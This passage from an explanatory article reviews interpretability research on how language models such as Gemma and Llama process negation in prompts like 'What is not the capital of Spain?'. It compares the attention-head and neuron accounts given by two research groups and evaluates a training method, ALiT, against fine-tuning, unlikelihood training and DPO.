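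Restoring five selected heads to their values on the original question undid 21.4% of the effect of "not", compared with 2.1% for heads chosen at random. Restoring 256 selected neurons undid 24.7%, and restoring both sets undid 35.2%. The rest of the effect must involve other parts of the network.

The neurons seem to work at least as much by suppressing the original answer as by promoting alternatives, which is how the researchers describe them. Doubling the changes that "not" caused in the neurons lowered the log-probability of the original answer by 8.3 and that of the alternative by 1.1. "Paris" became more likely relative to "Madrid" because the log-probability of "Madrid" fell further.

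### When the correction is too weak

When Gemma wrongly repeated its answer, it made the same kinds of change, but smaller ones. The head in layer 31 reduced its weight on the relevant words from 38.1% to 17.2%, about twice the level it reached in successful cases. Yoon and colleagues conclude that negation fails when the model does not suppress the original answer enough.

They tested this on 606 cases where Gemma had repeated itself. Blocking the information that five attention heads fetched from words such as "Spain" changed only 5% of the answers. Doubling the changes made by the feed-forward neurons altered 41%, and doing both altered 42%. Stronger correction can therefore fix many failures, mostly through the feed-forward layers, but over half remained. The heads also supported the original answer no more in failed cases than in successful ones, so the greater confidence behind repeated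 answers must come from elsewhere in the model.

### Training for a stronger correction

The researchers turned their diagnosis into a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It takes the change that "not" already causes in the model's logits and multiplies it by a number $\beta$ of at least 1:

$$\text{target}(\beta)=\ell_{\text{original}}+\beta\,(\ell_{\text{negated}}-\ell_{\text{original}})$$

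The method uses the smallest $\beta$, up to a limit of 20, at which some other answer leads the original one by as much as the original one used to lead. Suppose the logits of "Madrid" and "Paris" are 10 and 6 for the original question, a lead of 4, and 8 and 7 for the negated one. "Not" lowers "Madrid" by 2 and raises "Paris" by 1, so the target needs $\beta=8/3$, which puts "Madrid" at about 4.7 and "Paris" at about 8.7. A more confident original answer requires a larger correction. The method then trains the model to match the probabilities given by these target logits, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

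Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B-IT on questions from one of the six datasets and tested it on the other five. They compared ALiT with three other methods: fine-tuning on alternative answers; unlikelihood training, which only lowers the probability of the original answer; and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rewards the model for preferring an alternative to the original answer.

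| Training | Changed its answer | New answer of the right kind | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Fine-tuning on alternatives | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

Variety here is the share of answers other than the most common one for each kind of question. Unlikelihood training and DPO often replaced a city with something that was not a city. Fine-tuning on alternatives led the model to give a few stock answers. This is also a shortcut, because the model can avoid "Madrid" by saying "Paris" every time. The shortcut showed up in a separate breakdown of cases where the original answer was also the model's usual reply under negation. In these cases, fine-tuning reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%, while ALiT raised it to 40.2%.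 Even with ALiT, the model repeated its original answer in most of them.

ALiT changed the average score on four general tests by less than half a point. Its success shows that a model with the same attention design can learn to respond to "not" much more reliably with a different training objective. This result doesn't confirm the account of heads and neurons, because the targets use only the model's final logits.

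### Where the two accounts differ

Both studies find that models suppress the original answer and promote alternatives. The studies differ on whether the alternatives depend on what the sentence negates, and on why the models fail.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical prompt | "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" | "What is not the capital of Spain?" |
| Source of alternatives | A concept built from the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas" | The kind of answer required, plus the model's favourites |
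| Source of errors | Late attention promotes the associated answer | The correction is too weak or favours the original answer |
| Models inspected | Base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | Mainly Gemma 3-12B-IT, with checks on three others |

Differences between the tasks could explain much of the disagreement about alternatives. "Not a gas" leaves solids and liquids, which have names and familiar properties, but "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other place on Earth, and no concept covers exactly those places. A model could hardly construct a useful representation of that phrase, so it may default to a city it often predicts. If so, the same model could use construction for the first prompt and suppression for the second.

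Methods may matter as well. Zhou and colleagues' main evidence for construction is a list of promoted words, and it is hard to tell from this list whether the words reflect "not gas" or a general preference for words about states of matter. Yoon and colleagues compared questions with different original answers and found that the neurons tended to favour the same few candidates within each category. Making the same comparison with the prompts about gases and amphibians would show whether the promoted words depend on the negated phrase.

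Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, but nobody has ruled them out. Both groups examined Llama 3.1-8B, one using the base version and the other the instruction-trained version. Yoon and colleagues found weaker effects in Llama than in Gemma on several tests, although strengthening the same kinds of components changed 36% of Llama's repeated answers.

The accounts of failure are more similar than they appear, because a head that still retrieves "Madrid" from "Spain" despite the negation is in effect promoting the associated answer. Zhou and colleagues' intervention may have corrected more errors because it restricted all attention from a certain layer onwards, whereas Yoon and colleagues blocked a few paths in five heads. Restricting late attention on the questions about capitals would be a direct test. If it helped Gemma as much as it helped Llama, weak correction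 and competing attention could be two descriptions of the same failure.

Instructions not to mention something provide some independent evidence of competing heads. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told models not to mention a word and measured how likely they were to produce it. Switching off individual heads showed that early layers tended to suppress the word, while some heads in the middle layers made it more likely. Between 15 and 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the increase. But the researchers compared the word's probability with its level after a long stretch of other text, so part of the increase could come from any recent mention of the word.

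*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a forbidden concept was easier to detect in a model's internal vectors than one the prompt never mentioned, but harder to detect than one the prompt mentioned without forbidding it. The instruction therefore weakened the concept without removing it, much as "not" weakens "frog" in Zhou and colleagues' prompts.

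### How far the results extend

Both studies cover explicit negation in short prompts. Zhou and colleagues note that they did not study words such as "unhappy", "seldom" or "nobody". It is therefore unknown whether the attention that applies "not" also handles "nobody", which is one of the clearest cues for contradiction in NLI data and the word that classifiers most readily turn into a shortcut. Both studies also looked inside only fairly small open models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 repeat their answers too, but possibly for different reasons.

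A head's role may also change with the text. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) found heads in layers 4 to 6 of a small GPT-2 model that affected its response to negation. By the paper's measure, switching these heads off weakened that response on sentences built from the researchers' own templates, but slightly strengthened it on an outside dataset. A head that looks like a shortcut on prompts about amphibians could also be useful elsewhere, as BERT's word-matching heads were.

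Within these limits, attention is responsible for both the correct answer and the shortcut. Llama needs attention to connect "not" with "amphibian", and a few layers later attention helps bring back "frog". The operation is the same both times, so the difference must lie in the weights that the heads learned in pretraining. Neither study included a network without attention, but ELMo's errors with negation suggest that such a network could bring back "frog" through another mechanism.
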